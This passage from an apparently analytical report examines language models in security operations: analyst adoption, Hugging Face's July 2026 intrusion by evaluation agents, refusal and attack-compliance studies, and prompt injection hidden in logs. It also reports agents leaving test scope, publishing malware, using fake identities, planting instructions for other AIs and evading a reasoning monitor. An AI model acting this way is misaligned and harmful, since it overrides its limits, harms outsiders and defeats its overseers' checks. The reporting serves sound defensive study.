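Nath and colleagues suggest that active use is concentrated in scripts and reports because analysts control these tasks and can easily check the results. The posters didn't give this reason, but it makes sense. An analyst can try a search pattern on a few sample lines or compare a summary with the original, but checking a verdict that an alert is harmless may take as long as investigating the alert.

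The eSentire logs fit this explanation less well. Analysts there most often used GPT-4 to explain commands, and an analyst who doesn't know what a command does would have trouble noticing a wrong answer. They could look up each part of the command or run it on an isolated test machine, but then the model would save much less time. The most common use of GPT-4 at eSentire may therefore have been neither low-risk nor easy to check.

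Flexibility is another likely reason. One eSentire analyst used GPT-4 mostly for editing, others used it mainly for code, and the heaviest user used it for almost everything. Some appeared to use it for CVs or performance reviews. A specialised triage product can't do all these tasks. Singh and colleagues inferred this flexibility from the range of queries and did not interview the analysts about their reasons.

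Some teams probably use a general-purpose model because their employer already pays for it, and analysts need little reason to try a tool they already have. This explanation has the least direct evidence. None of the three studies counted people who chose a model because they had a licence for it. However, eSentire's analysts used a service that their employer had set up and announced on Slack. Microsoft Copilot was the second most mentioned general-purpose product on Reddit, and many companies already have a contract with Microsoft.

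### Whether missing documentation affects the choice

Nath and colleagues group practitioners' opinions under capabilities, efficiency, reliability, security and privacy, autonomy, and cost. Provider documentation is not among these categories or the nine challenges that Thurner and colleagues draw from their interviews. If missing documentation put many people off, it should appear among the reasons for not adopting a model. The Reddit posters instead cite disappointing trials, cost, satisfaction with existing automation, company bans and plain dislike of AI. But none of the researchers set out to study provider documentation, so this is weak evidence that practitioners don't care about it.

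Documentation could reduce some of the problems people describe. One eSentire analyst repeatedly asked GPT-4 which version it was, the kind of fact a model card records, and then stopped using it. A Reddit user described a workplace where the CISO was unsure what the security risks were and the chief risk officer didn't know where to place them on the company's risk matrix. One of the European interviewees was convinced that no regulations applied to language models in a SOC, while another considered the regulations "showstoppers".

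GAO's November 2026 assessment lists insufficient data and insufficient guidance on how to use AI security tools among defenders' difficulties, and adds that the tools are hard to test. One of its options for policymakers is to validate the tools' output before and during deployment. GAO based the assessment on published literature, interviews and a multiday meeting of experts. It is good evidence that specialists see a shortage of guidance, but it doesn't count the SOCs that looked for guidance and failed to find it.

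The most likely interpretation is that documentation has little effect on whether an analyst opens a chat window, but more effect on whether a manager can approve a larger role for the model. One CISO asked Thurner and colleagues whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO or the vendor would be responsible if a model made a mistake. A provider's statement of suitable uses would give the manager something to cite, though it wouldn't settle who is responsible.

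### Wrong answers and the work of checking them

The people who like the speed of language models also distrust their answers. On Reddit, 55 posts about reliability were negative and three were positive. The most common complaint was that models invent things. One user made up a malware name, and the model supplied a description of it. Another warned that models can also invent evidence for a wrong conclusion, which is worse in an investigation because an analyst would use the evidence to catch the error.

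Checking the model's output uses up some of the time saved. One user's company had replaced its response-automation software with a workflow built on a language model, and the user estimated that staff spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. Only ten posts raised this problem. It may be uncommon, or people may not track the time they spend checking.

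Over-reliance on models received the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews, ahead of invented answers, and a few participants admitted that they didn't always verify output. A SOC manager described how this could happen. People find that a model works for everyday tasks, skip one review because that is easier, and then keep skipping them. Some participants also thought that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, which is a problem because juniors usually gain the most from having things explained.

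Most interviewees wanted models to lean towards false alarms, so that a person would make the final check. A false alarm is the safer error for a single alert, but across a whole SOC this bias would add to the false alarms that led many teams to try a language model. Tired analysts are also more likely to accept a model's answer without checking it.

SANS ran a separate survey on AI in 2026, which the Journal of Accountancy covered in *As AI use in cybersecurity rises so do the risks*. Active use of AI in cybersecurity strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year, and the share of practitioners reporting significant shortcomings in threat detection and response rose from 45% to 63%. That second increase may partly reflect heavier use, since people who use a tool more have more chances to see it fail. Two-thirds said that AI guidance had steered them wrong at least once, which doesn't tell us how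 often it was wrong. Trust in AI's decisions is now the most common obstacle to integrating it, named by 40%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*.

### Confidential data sent to outside services

Unintended leaks were the most common privacy and security concern on Reddit, appearing in 31 posts. Users worried that colleagues would paste company information into a public chatbot and that the provider might keep it or train on it. One user wrote that their company had blocked public language models because staff kept pasting in company information.

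The most concrete account comes from the CISO of the company with more than 150,000 employees, who told Thurner and colleagues that employees get around the company's safeguards by forwarding company data to their private email accounts so they can enter it into ChatGPT. This is one manager's report, without a date, a volume of data or any known harm, and the employees weren't necessarily SOC analysts. It is still informative because it describes people actively working around a control. If staff use personal accounts, any retention terms the employer has negotiated for its own account don't apply, and the employer may never learn what data they shared. A ban with no approved alternative could make this more common.

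eSentire provided an alternative. Its gateway sent queries to OpenAI under an agreement that OpenAI would delete the data after 30 days and not train on it, and the company could monitor use. Analysts could enter public information and non-sensitive internal information, but nothing that the law or a contract protected. The cost of such a rule is that the model can't see much of what an investigation depends on. A company that allows more has to rely on the provider's retention terms or run the model itself.

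A model inside the company can expose data too. One red teamer found a misconfigured Copilot that let them see every employee's salary data. Running a model locally wouldn't prevent that, because the problem was what the assistant had permission to read. Participants also raised, without being asked, the danger of hostile instructions in the model's input, and one pointed out that a model on the company's own server is still a target.

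### Why continued use doesn't establish accuracy

Four eSentire analysts used GPT-4 in May 2023. By February 2024, the monthly number was 25, and daily queries had risen from under ten to more than 30. People rarely return to a tool they find useless, so the growth is reasonable evidence that some analysts found it helpful. It is much weaker evidence that the answers were right, because analysts who never noticed an error would also have kept using it. One analyst stopped after two wrong answers in a row, and another after the model refused a request, but two others kept using it for months after encountering apparent errors.

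Singh and colleagues did not grade GPT-4's answers. eSentire had removed identifying details before sharing the data, which made it hard to judge an answer in context, and the researchers had no record of how the investigations turned out. They also can't say whether the model made triage faster. Their study covers volunteers at one company using a 2023 model that had access to almost none of the company's data. A current model running as an agent with access to the logs could do far better or fail in different ways.

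A more basic problem with self-reports is that practitioners notice false alarms, which they investigate, much more easily than missed attacks, which they may never learn about. The 18 Reddit posts that described language models as good at removing false alarms are therefore hard to interpret. One user wrote that a tool had reduced half a million alerts and events a month to between one and three relevant alerts a day, and had found things they couldn't see themselves. The tool could be working very well, or it could be discarding a real intrusion every week, and the user would notice little difference. To find out, somebody would have to investigate a sample of what the tool discarded, or run it on a recorded attack whose malicious events are already known.

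## A case report: Hugging Face's investigation of July 2026

AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face published an account that names the model it used to investigate, and other parties to the incident later published their own. OpenAI has since traced the intrusion to one of its own cybersecurity evaluations, in which agents went looking for the test's solutions. Hugging Face didn't know this during its investigation.

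### How the team noticed

The first model involved triaged alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a pipeline that uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in the company's security records. Several of those signals together pointed to the compromise. The company doesn't name the triage model or give its false alarm rate.

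The triage worked, but it was late. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's summary of a later report, lists 3,779 recorded attacker actions on Thursday 9 July, 1,135 on Friday, 7,677 on Saturday, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday, about 94% of the recorded actions took place before the day of detection.

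Several security tools had produced alerts by then, according to noze, but Hugging Face had not raised their priority or connected them while the attack was running. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay. The pipeline detected the attack but was partly responsible for the delay, and one detection isn't enough to estimate how many other attacks it would miss.

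People then contained the attack by closing the vulnerable code paths, rebuilding the compromised machines and replacing stolen credentials. Some press coverage attributed this work to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that the team used for its investigation, as in the headline *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026). Hugging Face credits the model only with analysis.

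### Blocked requests

To find out what the attacker had done, the team first sent its logs to frontier models through commercial APIs. The logs contained many real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channel used to control the compromised machines. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

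The disclosure didn't name the models. On 24 July, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) identified them as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Hugging Face itself named Opus and Fable three days later in a technical timeline. According to the timeline, the models "refused a large part of that work", so they presumably did some of it.

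It isn't clear whether the models declined the work or a separate filter stopped the requests. Hugging Face first said that the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, and later that the models refused them. The difference matters to a SOC because a provider can loosen a filter for a verified customer more easily than it can undo a refusal trained into the model. The disclosure also omits the number of requests and whether the company had applied to a trusted-access programme. It is good evidence that safeguards can block a defender's requests at a critical time, but it doesn't include enough information to calculate a refusal rate.

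### What GLM-5.2 did

The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, had released the model in mid-June. Hugging Face used NVIDIA's compressed build, which stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, inside the company.

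Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the timeline of 27 July, covers the investigation in more detail. According to a long extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the attacking agents had used a code sandbox at another company as their base, and Hugging Face's team retrieved some of the agents' own logs from it while stopping the intrusion. The team then matched those entries to records from its own platform. It was lucky to get the attackers' logs, and few SOCs can count on doing so. An analyst investigating the accountant's São Paulo sign-in would normally have only the company's own records.

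Hugging Face ran analysis agents over the whole log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials that the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It doesn't explain its estimate of days, but it is believable that the agents were faster. In a passage reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the team calls reconstructing 17,600 actions by hand "impractical".

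GLM-5.2 also helped to decode the attacker's messages. The agents had split their data into chunks, compressed it and scrambled it with a key. According to noze, a plain search of the logs recovered only 25% of the exposed secrets, and applying the key recovered four times as many. These are probably the same measurement, with everything found after decoding counted as 100%. If so, the figure doesn't account for secrets that both searches missed. It also measures the benefit of decoding rather than of using GLM-5.2, since an analyst who had worked out the key could have written a short script to decode the data.

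Decoding suits a language model because mistakes are easy to notice. The wrong key produces gibberish, and the attacker's message format included checksums. There is no such check for telling decoys from real damage. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, describes logs polluted with the agents' monologues and with test code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The team couldn't tell decoys from real damage, so it sensibly rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. This suggests that the model's sorting had not established which was which on those machines.

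### Documentation and checking

Little documentation supported using GLM-5.2 for the investigation. NVIDIA (2026) describes the model in its card for the compressed build as "for reasoning and coding" and lists its uses as AI agents, chatbots, systems that answer from retrieved documents, and "other AI-powered applications". Incident response would fit only under the last of these. The Cloud Security Alliance had found nothing on defensive use of GLM-4.6, an earlier model in the same series. Hugging Face's disclosure cites no guidance from Z.ai on forensic work.

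The disclosure doesn't mention any vetting of GLM-5.2 before the incident either. Hugging Face had little time for it, since NVIDIA had published its build on 25 June, two weeks before the attack started. Hugging Face's main advice to other defenders is to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident", and it seems to have learned this from not having one.

The exact build can matter a great deal. Umans, a company that serves models for coding, describes in *GLM-5.2 NVFP4* how it tested a build of GLM-5.2 in the same compressed format from 29 June to 2 July. The build was very fast, but Umans withdrew it because the quality was poor. A good result from the full model therefore wouldn't automatically carry over to the compressed one. This doesn't mean that Hugging Face's results were bad, since coding for volunteers is a different job from reading attack logs.

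Hugging Face reports no error rate for the analysis, but some of its conclusions rest on evidence that doesn't depend on a language model. According to noze, network records rule out bulk copying from a database that the attacker read. Hugging Face's published software packages also match their expected digital fingerprints. These checks support the finding that matters most to customers, that the attacker accessed only five datasets of customer content.

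Breached.company, a site that covers security breaches, compared reports from OpenAI, Hugging Face, the AI evaluator METR, and JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited. It found that the reports corroborate each other on the forensics. They aren't fully independent, since OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* is an outside analysis of more than 500 files that the attacker had left in public repositories.

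These reports also corrected the early account. Hugging Face's timeline describes "an autonomous AI agent", whereas METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes many agents coordinating on an unauthorised message board. A victim probably couldn't have seen this coordination from its side, so it would be unfair to count the omission as GLM-5.2's mistake. The broad agreement between the accounts is reassuring about the investigation as a whole, but it doesn't show what the model got right and what Hugging Face's engineers corrected.

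### An unusual team

Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so it had staff who could set one up during a crisis. It also had the hardware. eigen-ai-labs' *GLM 5.2 NVFP4*, the card for another compressed build, recommends eight graphics processors with 96 GB of memory each. In comments on the disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for teams without such machines. Another replied that four of NVIDIA's Spark computers could run GLM-5.2 without being too expensive. Neither had test results, and most SOCs would need to know whether a smaller model is enough.

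The case also doesn't show which model is best at the analysis. Opus and Fable didn't get to do most of it, so we don't know whether they would have done it better. GLM-5.2 was more useful that week because it did the work, but that is little evidence of its accuracy.

Comparable public cases are scarce. A commenter on the disclosure called it one of the first documented instances of the technique. Some people in the Reddit posts and interviews use general-purpose models for triage and response, but they don't describe an incident that outsiders can examine. Companies are also more likely to publish blog posts about successful investigations. A company whose model misread the logs might never find out, and might not publicise the error if it did.

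### The argument over who controls the safeguards

Talos, Cisco's threat research group, used the case to argue that defenders should control their own models. It uses the term "safety penalty" for the harm to defenders when a model refuses security work. Attackers can avoid this penalty by choosing a model that doesn't refuse them, whereas a SOC that depends on a hosted model can lose access during an incident. Talos proposes "operational sovereignty", meaning that the organisation has the final say over what its AI may do. The AI would still have safeguards, but the organisation would set them. This would also protect a team from providers' unannounced changes to models and policies.

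Talos describes four ways to do this, each with a drawback. A team can host a model itself, which requires scarce hardware and specialist staff. It can rent dedicated capacity from a company that adds no filters, but this is often in short supply, and using shared machines instead may reintroduce the filters. It can keep a hosted model for most work and automatically send refused requests to a smaller model that it controls, but the two models may interpret the same request differently. An industry could also fund a shared model, but the industry's members would have to agree on rules, and they would all need the model at once during a widespread attack.

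The argument about dependence is strong, but Talos overstates how well this case supports it. Talos writes that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response. Some delay is likely, but Hugging Face doesn't report one, and it describes the analysis as a whole as much faster than usual. The attacker also faced fewer restrictions because OpenAI had switched off its production safety classifiers and reduced the models' refusals for the evaluation, not because the attacker had chosen an unrestricted open-weight model. An ordinary criminal renting the same models couldn't make those changes.

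Talos also argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders increasingly accept restrictions without getting better capabilities in return. The remaining gap depends on the task, and a SOC would have to measure it.

Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion, writing that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its feedback with the providers. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, Mari DeGrazia, who teaches a SANS course on using local models in forensics, also stops short of Talos's position. She argues for local models on grounds of privacy, cost and freedom from content restrictions, but advises against using them exclusively.

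Others used the incident in a wider dispute about open-weight models. *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites it as a clear example of open models helping cyber defence, at a time of heavy lobbying against them. Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a US ban on Chinese models would have stopped an American company from defending itself. That goes too far, since the company could have tried another open-weight model. Sherman's call for benchmarks based on practitioners' experience is more useful, because one incident can't establish which country's models are better for defence.

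Many of these commentators have something to gain, though that doesn't make their advice wrong. Cisco publishes its own security model, and Hugging Face's business benefits when companies run open-weight models. Four days after the disclosure, Hugging Face staff published *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide to running such models addressed to "every enterprise security team".

The closest thing to a public response from Anthropic came in September and concerned GLM-5.2's successor. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with safeguards. It concludes that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the capabilities available to malicious actors, but accepts that the model can also help defenders. Anthropic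 competes with Z.ai, but its concern that attackers can use the same help is fair.

Providers offer trusted-access programmes to address that problem, but Lee doubts that these are enough during an incident: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The timing supports him, since Hugging Face's analysis took hours once the company had a model that would do the work, whereas even Anthropic's target for deciding on applications is two days.

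## Controlled tests of refusals, hostile input and overreach

Hugging Face's experience shows that safeguards can block a defender's requests, but measuring how often this happens takes many requests and a way to score the answers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 requests that students wrote during the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The students therefore had a legitimate reason to ask.

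### Refusals of defenders' requests

The three models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Together they refused 12.2% of requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. They refused no requests for log analysis, the kind of help a team would need to review the accountant's sign-in history.

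The study's headline result is that requests containing any of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 2.72 times as often as the rest (30.5% compared with 11.2%). Campbell and colleagues sorted the students' requests by whether a keyword appeared, rather than comparing each request with a reworded version. They describe the two groups as semantically equivalent, but a request that mentions a payload is probably about something different from one that doesn't, so the word itself may not have caused the refusal. The percentages also imply that only about 120 requests contained a keyword, and that nearly nine in ten refused requests contained none.

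Mentioning authorisation seemed to make refusal more likely. The refusal rate was 21.8% for requests that mentioned the blue team, the competition or other signs of authorisation, and 11.6% for the rest. It was 50.0% for requests with both a keyword and a sign of authorisation, but that group works out to only about ten requests.

The study's one paired test also concerns authorisation. The researchers removed the claims of permission from refused requests and kept the technical content, and the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the keyword comparison, but the study describes no control in which the researchers sent the same requests again unchanged. A model can answer the same request differently on a second try, so some of these might have succeeded without rewording. In the published example, a student wanted a tool that would try default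 passwords on every web application on a network, to train competitors. Llama refused, perhaps rightly, and then helped with the reworded version.

The scoring probably made all of these rates too high. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list of typical refusal phrases. The list included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might easily contain. Three of the researchers read 200 answers and judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had counted 50%. The program and the readers agreed on 80% of the answers, so about 35 of the program's 100 refusals were false and it missed about five real ones.

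All three models in the study date from 2024. The blocked requests at Hugging Face show that the problem still existed in July 2026, but the 43.8% figure isn't a reliable predictor of what a current model will do. The order of the tasks is more likely to hold, because a question about malware will usually sound more like an attack than a question about a log.

Campbell and colleagues tested only single questions and answers, but they expect refusals to do more harm when an agent is doing the work. An analyst can reword a refused question, whereas an agent might skip the step and report that it had finished.

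### Compliance with attack requests

Tests on newer models have found the opposite problem. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to attack websites connected with government, healthcare, power and transport, which the researchers think a model should always refuse to do. In the easy version, the target was a bare practice page shown at a real organisation's web address. In the realistic version, the agent saw the organisation's real website at its real address, plus an inserted page with a security flaw. The table gives the share of attempts each model refused.

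| Model | Practice page | Real site with an inserted page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |

Most of the models refused to attack a harmless page and then agreed to attack what looked like a working public service. The wording of the requests is a likely reason. The requests in the realistic version included a scope and rules of engagement, as a client and a professional tester would set out before starting work. When the researchers later asked the models why they had gone ahead, these terms were among the reasons they gave most often. But a model's explanation is weak evidence of the cause. In a third version, where the task was only to plan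 an assessment of a real site, 69% of the explanations cited a defensive purpose that the request had not mentioned.

The web address also had a large effect on whether the models recognised a site as real. When the researchers made the same real websites appear at "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself, the models recognised them as real at most 15% of the time. Recognising a real site often didn't change what the models did. The researchers wanted the agent to examine its surroundings, see that the target was real and refuse, but it did so in only 18 of 800 runs with the real sites at their real addresses.

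A low refusal rate isn't necessarily a fault. Hospitals hire people to attack their websites, and a model that always refused would be useless for that work. Jones and colleagues accept that an agent has no reliable way to check whether its user has permission.

A model can refuse defenders and help attackers if its decision depends mainly on how the request sounds. A malware analyst has to paste in the malware, which is full of signs of an attack, while a criminal can write a calm request for a security assessment. Making the model stricter would then stop the analyst before it stopped the criminal. Campbell and colleagues' data partly support this explanation. A program given only a numerical summary of each request's meaning predicted refusals fairly well, scoring 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

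The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar pattern of refusals in GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 questions that stated a malicious purpose. It refused none of ten tasks that required it to develop a working exploit but stated no such purpose.

Claims of permission were associated with more refusals in the student study but fewer in the website tests. The website tests used newer models, which may explain the difference, but a page of formal terms may also be more persuasive than "I'm on the blue team". Neither study separates these explanations.

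### Instructions hidden in logs

Attackers write some of what a SOC's model reads, including phishing emails, malware and parts of the logs. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that this makes indirect prompt injection unusually easy. Someone who wants to plant instructions in a company's documents has to find a way to insert them, but security systems record suspicious traffic automatically, so an attack can arrive with an instruction to ignore it.

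Pandey and Bhujang tested hostile input with artificial logs, using 120 malicious entries and 80 harmless ones in each condition. They added one of four kinds of text to every malicious entry: a blunt order to ignore previous instructions, a false claim of authority, an imitation of the formatting around the log, or an instruction that resembled encoded data. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then labelled the entry, summarised it or recommended a response.

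The blunt order never made the model label a malicious entry as benign. With no defences, the false claim of authority succeeded 68% of the time. The imitation formatting corrupted 96% of summaries, usually by making the model leave out the attack or play it down. Hardly any of those summaries contained an explicit verdict of "benign", so a filter that searched for one would have missed nearly all of them.

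The researchers tried three simple defences. The table shows how often the most successful of the four attacks worked against each.

| Task | No defence | Log fields marked as untrusted | Marked, with suspicious phrases removed | Marked, with a fixed set of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarising | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommending a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

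Across all four attacks, the average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% when the model had to choose from a fixed set of answers. The average overstates how well the defences work, because it includes two attacks that rarely worked and that an attacker would soon abandon. A fixed set of answers also does little to protect labelling tasks, because the model reads the false claim before choosing an answer.

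All 48 of the study's conditions altered the malicious entries, so the study doesn't directly measure how many the model would have missed without the alterations. That number was probably small, because the model labelled none of them as benign when the blunt order was present. The published rates also cover only malicious entries, so they don't show whether a defence caused more false alarms.

An intrusion usually leaves more than one log entry, so the success rate for single entries overstates the chance of hiding a whole intrusion. If a false claim worked on 68% of entries and each result were independent, it would hide all ten entries of an intrusion only about 2% of the time. The results probably aren't independent, since a claim that works on a model once may well work again, so the actual chance is probably higher than 2%.

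This test used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, without tools. Results can change quickly between generations of models. Pandey and Bhujang's simulation, based on earlier research, predicted that the blunt order would succeed 92% of the time, but it never succeeded.

A public competition tested stronger models acting as agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final message to the user. The success rate was 3.2% overall and ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

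One scenario resembles alert triage. A user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and hidden text in a marketing message makes the agent mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. An attacker could try the same thing on an agent that sorts alerts, and the analyst would see a normal-looking report.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound because contestants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger. This is only partly right, because the rates average over attempts by beginners and experts, and most scenarios exclude attacks that worked but were visible to the user. Real attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is 63%.

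CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that more capable models weren't consistently more resistant to attack. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones too, but the reverse was rare.

### Government tests of open-weight models

In CAISI's own hijacking test, an agent works with made-up emails, calendars and documents, some of which contain hidden instructions. For each model, CAISI used one set of cases to find the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then measured that attack on another set. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran a second test with an automated system that kept refining its attacks. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed US models. The second test covered only one malicious task and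 one way of delivering it, so the ranking is tentative.

CAISI's findings are encouraging for a team in Hugging Face's position, but the report probably came out too late for Hugging Face to use. It is dated 8 July but includes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face published its disclosure. CAISI also tested a different compressed version of the model from the one Hugging Face ran.

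F5, a company that sells security products, reported a much worse result for GLM-5.2 in July 2026. The model scored 46.58 on F5's index of resistance to common attacks, compared with 81.13 for the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B and 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. Both findings can be right, because F5's index combines prompt injection with jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's safeguards. A SOC faces much more risk from malicious text in its logs than from its own analysts, so CAISI's test is more relevant.

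Other open-weight models have also done badly on CAISI's tests. In September 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek's models far more susceptible to hijacking than leading US models. Its testers more easily tricked DeepSeek's models into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. A team therefore can't infer a model's resistance to hijacking from the fact that it is open-weight.

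In its comparisons with US models, CAISI also compared whole systems. It tested the hosted US models with their providers' filters on and the open-weight models as downloaded, with no added filters. This is a realistic comparison for a buyer, but a team that adds its own filters could get a different result.

Kimi K3, which came out after GLM-5.2, has weak safeguards against misuse. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with exploit development and offensive operations in a joint test by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. A model that readily helps attackers would probably also help someone investigate an attack, but the test didn't measure defensive work.

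### Agents that left their tests

An agent can also do harm without hostile input, by going too far in pursuing its task. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth case and searched about 481 million transcripts without finding others as serious. In all four cases, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet accessible. None of the instructions specified which systems were in scope.

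The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. It published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository for Python code, and 15 outside machines installed it. One of those machines leaked login credentials, which the model used to get into a real security company's database.

Throughout the run, Mythos 5 described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic at first took this largely at face value, but later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, they judged that 79% of the pieces pointed to a real system. During the run, the model clearly reached that conclusion about 1% of the time.

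The researchers also restarted the run from various points with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility, but didn't significantly change its actions. An unambiguous statement that it was real stopped the model from uploading the software by its original route. A reminder to stay within scope stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

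Other Claude models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as in scope because it shared a name with the fictional one. It went ahead much less often when given added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but in most reruns it carried on.

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cyber test on seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the providers' filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Those ten were nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

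In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also planted instructions where it expected other people's AI tools to read them. AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI attributes some of this to the test's design. A mistake in some of the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve within its scope, and the agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. But agents also went beyond the scope in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

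In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the incident in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other providers' models. Anthropic published its own analysis of the same behaviour in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

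### Overreach in defensive work

In these attack exercises, the agents were told to break into something, had weaker safeguards than ordinary customers get, and in some cases had no legitimate way to succeed. In Anthropic's simulated version of one such task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These percentages can't be used to estimate how often an agent investigating the accountant's sign-in would exceed its authority, because that agent would have a different task and no reason to attack anyone.

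Anthropic believes that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and that its released models' safeguards would add protection. It found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. This is less reassuring for a SOC than for most customers, because trusted-access programmes relax those filters and a self-hosted open-weight model has none unless the team adds them. A defensive agent that goes too far might also disable accounts or disconnect a server, and a filter for cyberattacks may not flag these ordinary administrative actions.

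The fading effect of reminders seems more likely to carry over to defensive work. Anthropic saw the same thing in the other two incidents it examined closely, and the pattern doesn't appear specific to attacking. At the start of an investigation that lasts hours, a SOC might tell an agent not to touch the payroll server. Limits on its tools and permissions would still apply at the end, even if the agent had stopped following the instruction.

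Biased reading of evidence could also affect triage. An agent that decides early on that the São Paulo sign-in came from a VPN might interpret all later evidence to fit. These experiments did not test this, but the gap between 79% and 1% suggests that a second copy of the model might catch some of these mistakes if it were given the evidence without the first copy's reasoning.

Reading an agent's explanations may not be enough to catch unsanctioned activity. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the system to treat the model's surroundings as simulated. AISI discovered its own incident when general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. By then, the activity had been going on for up to three days.

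## Question-and-answer benchmarks of security knowledge

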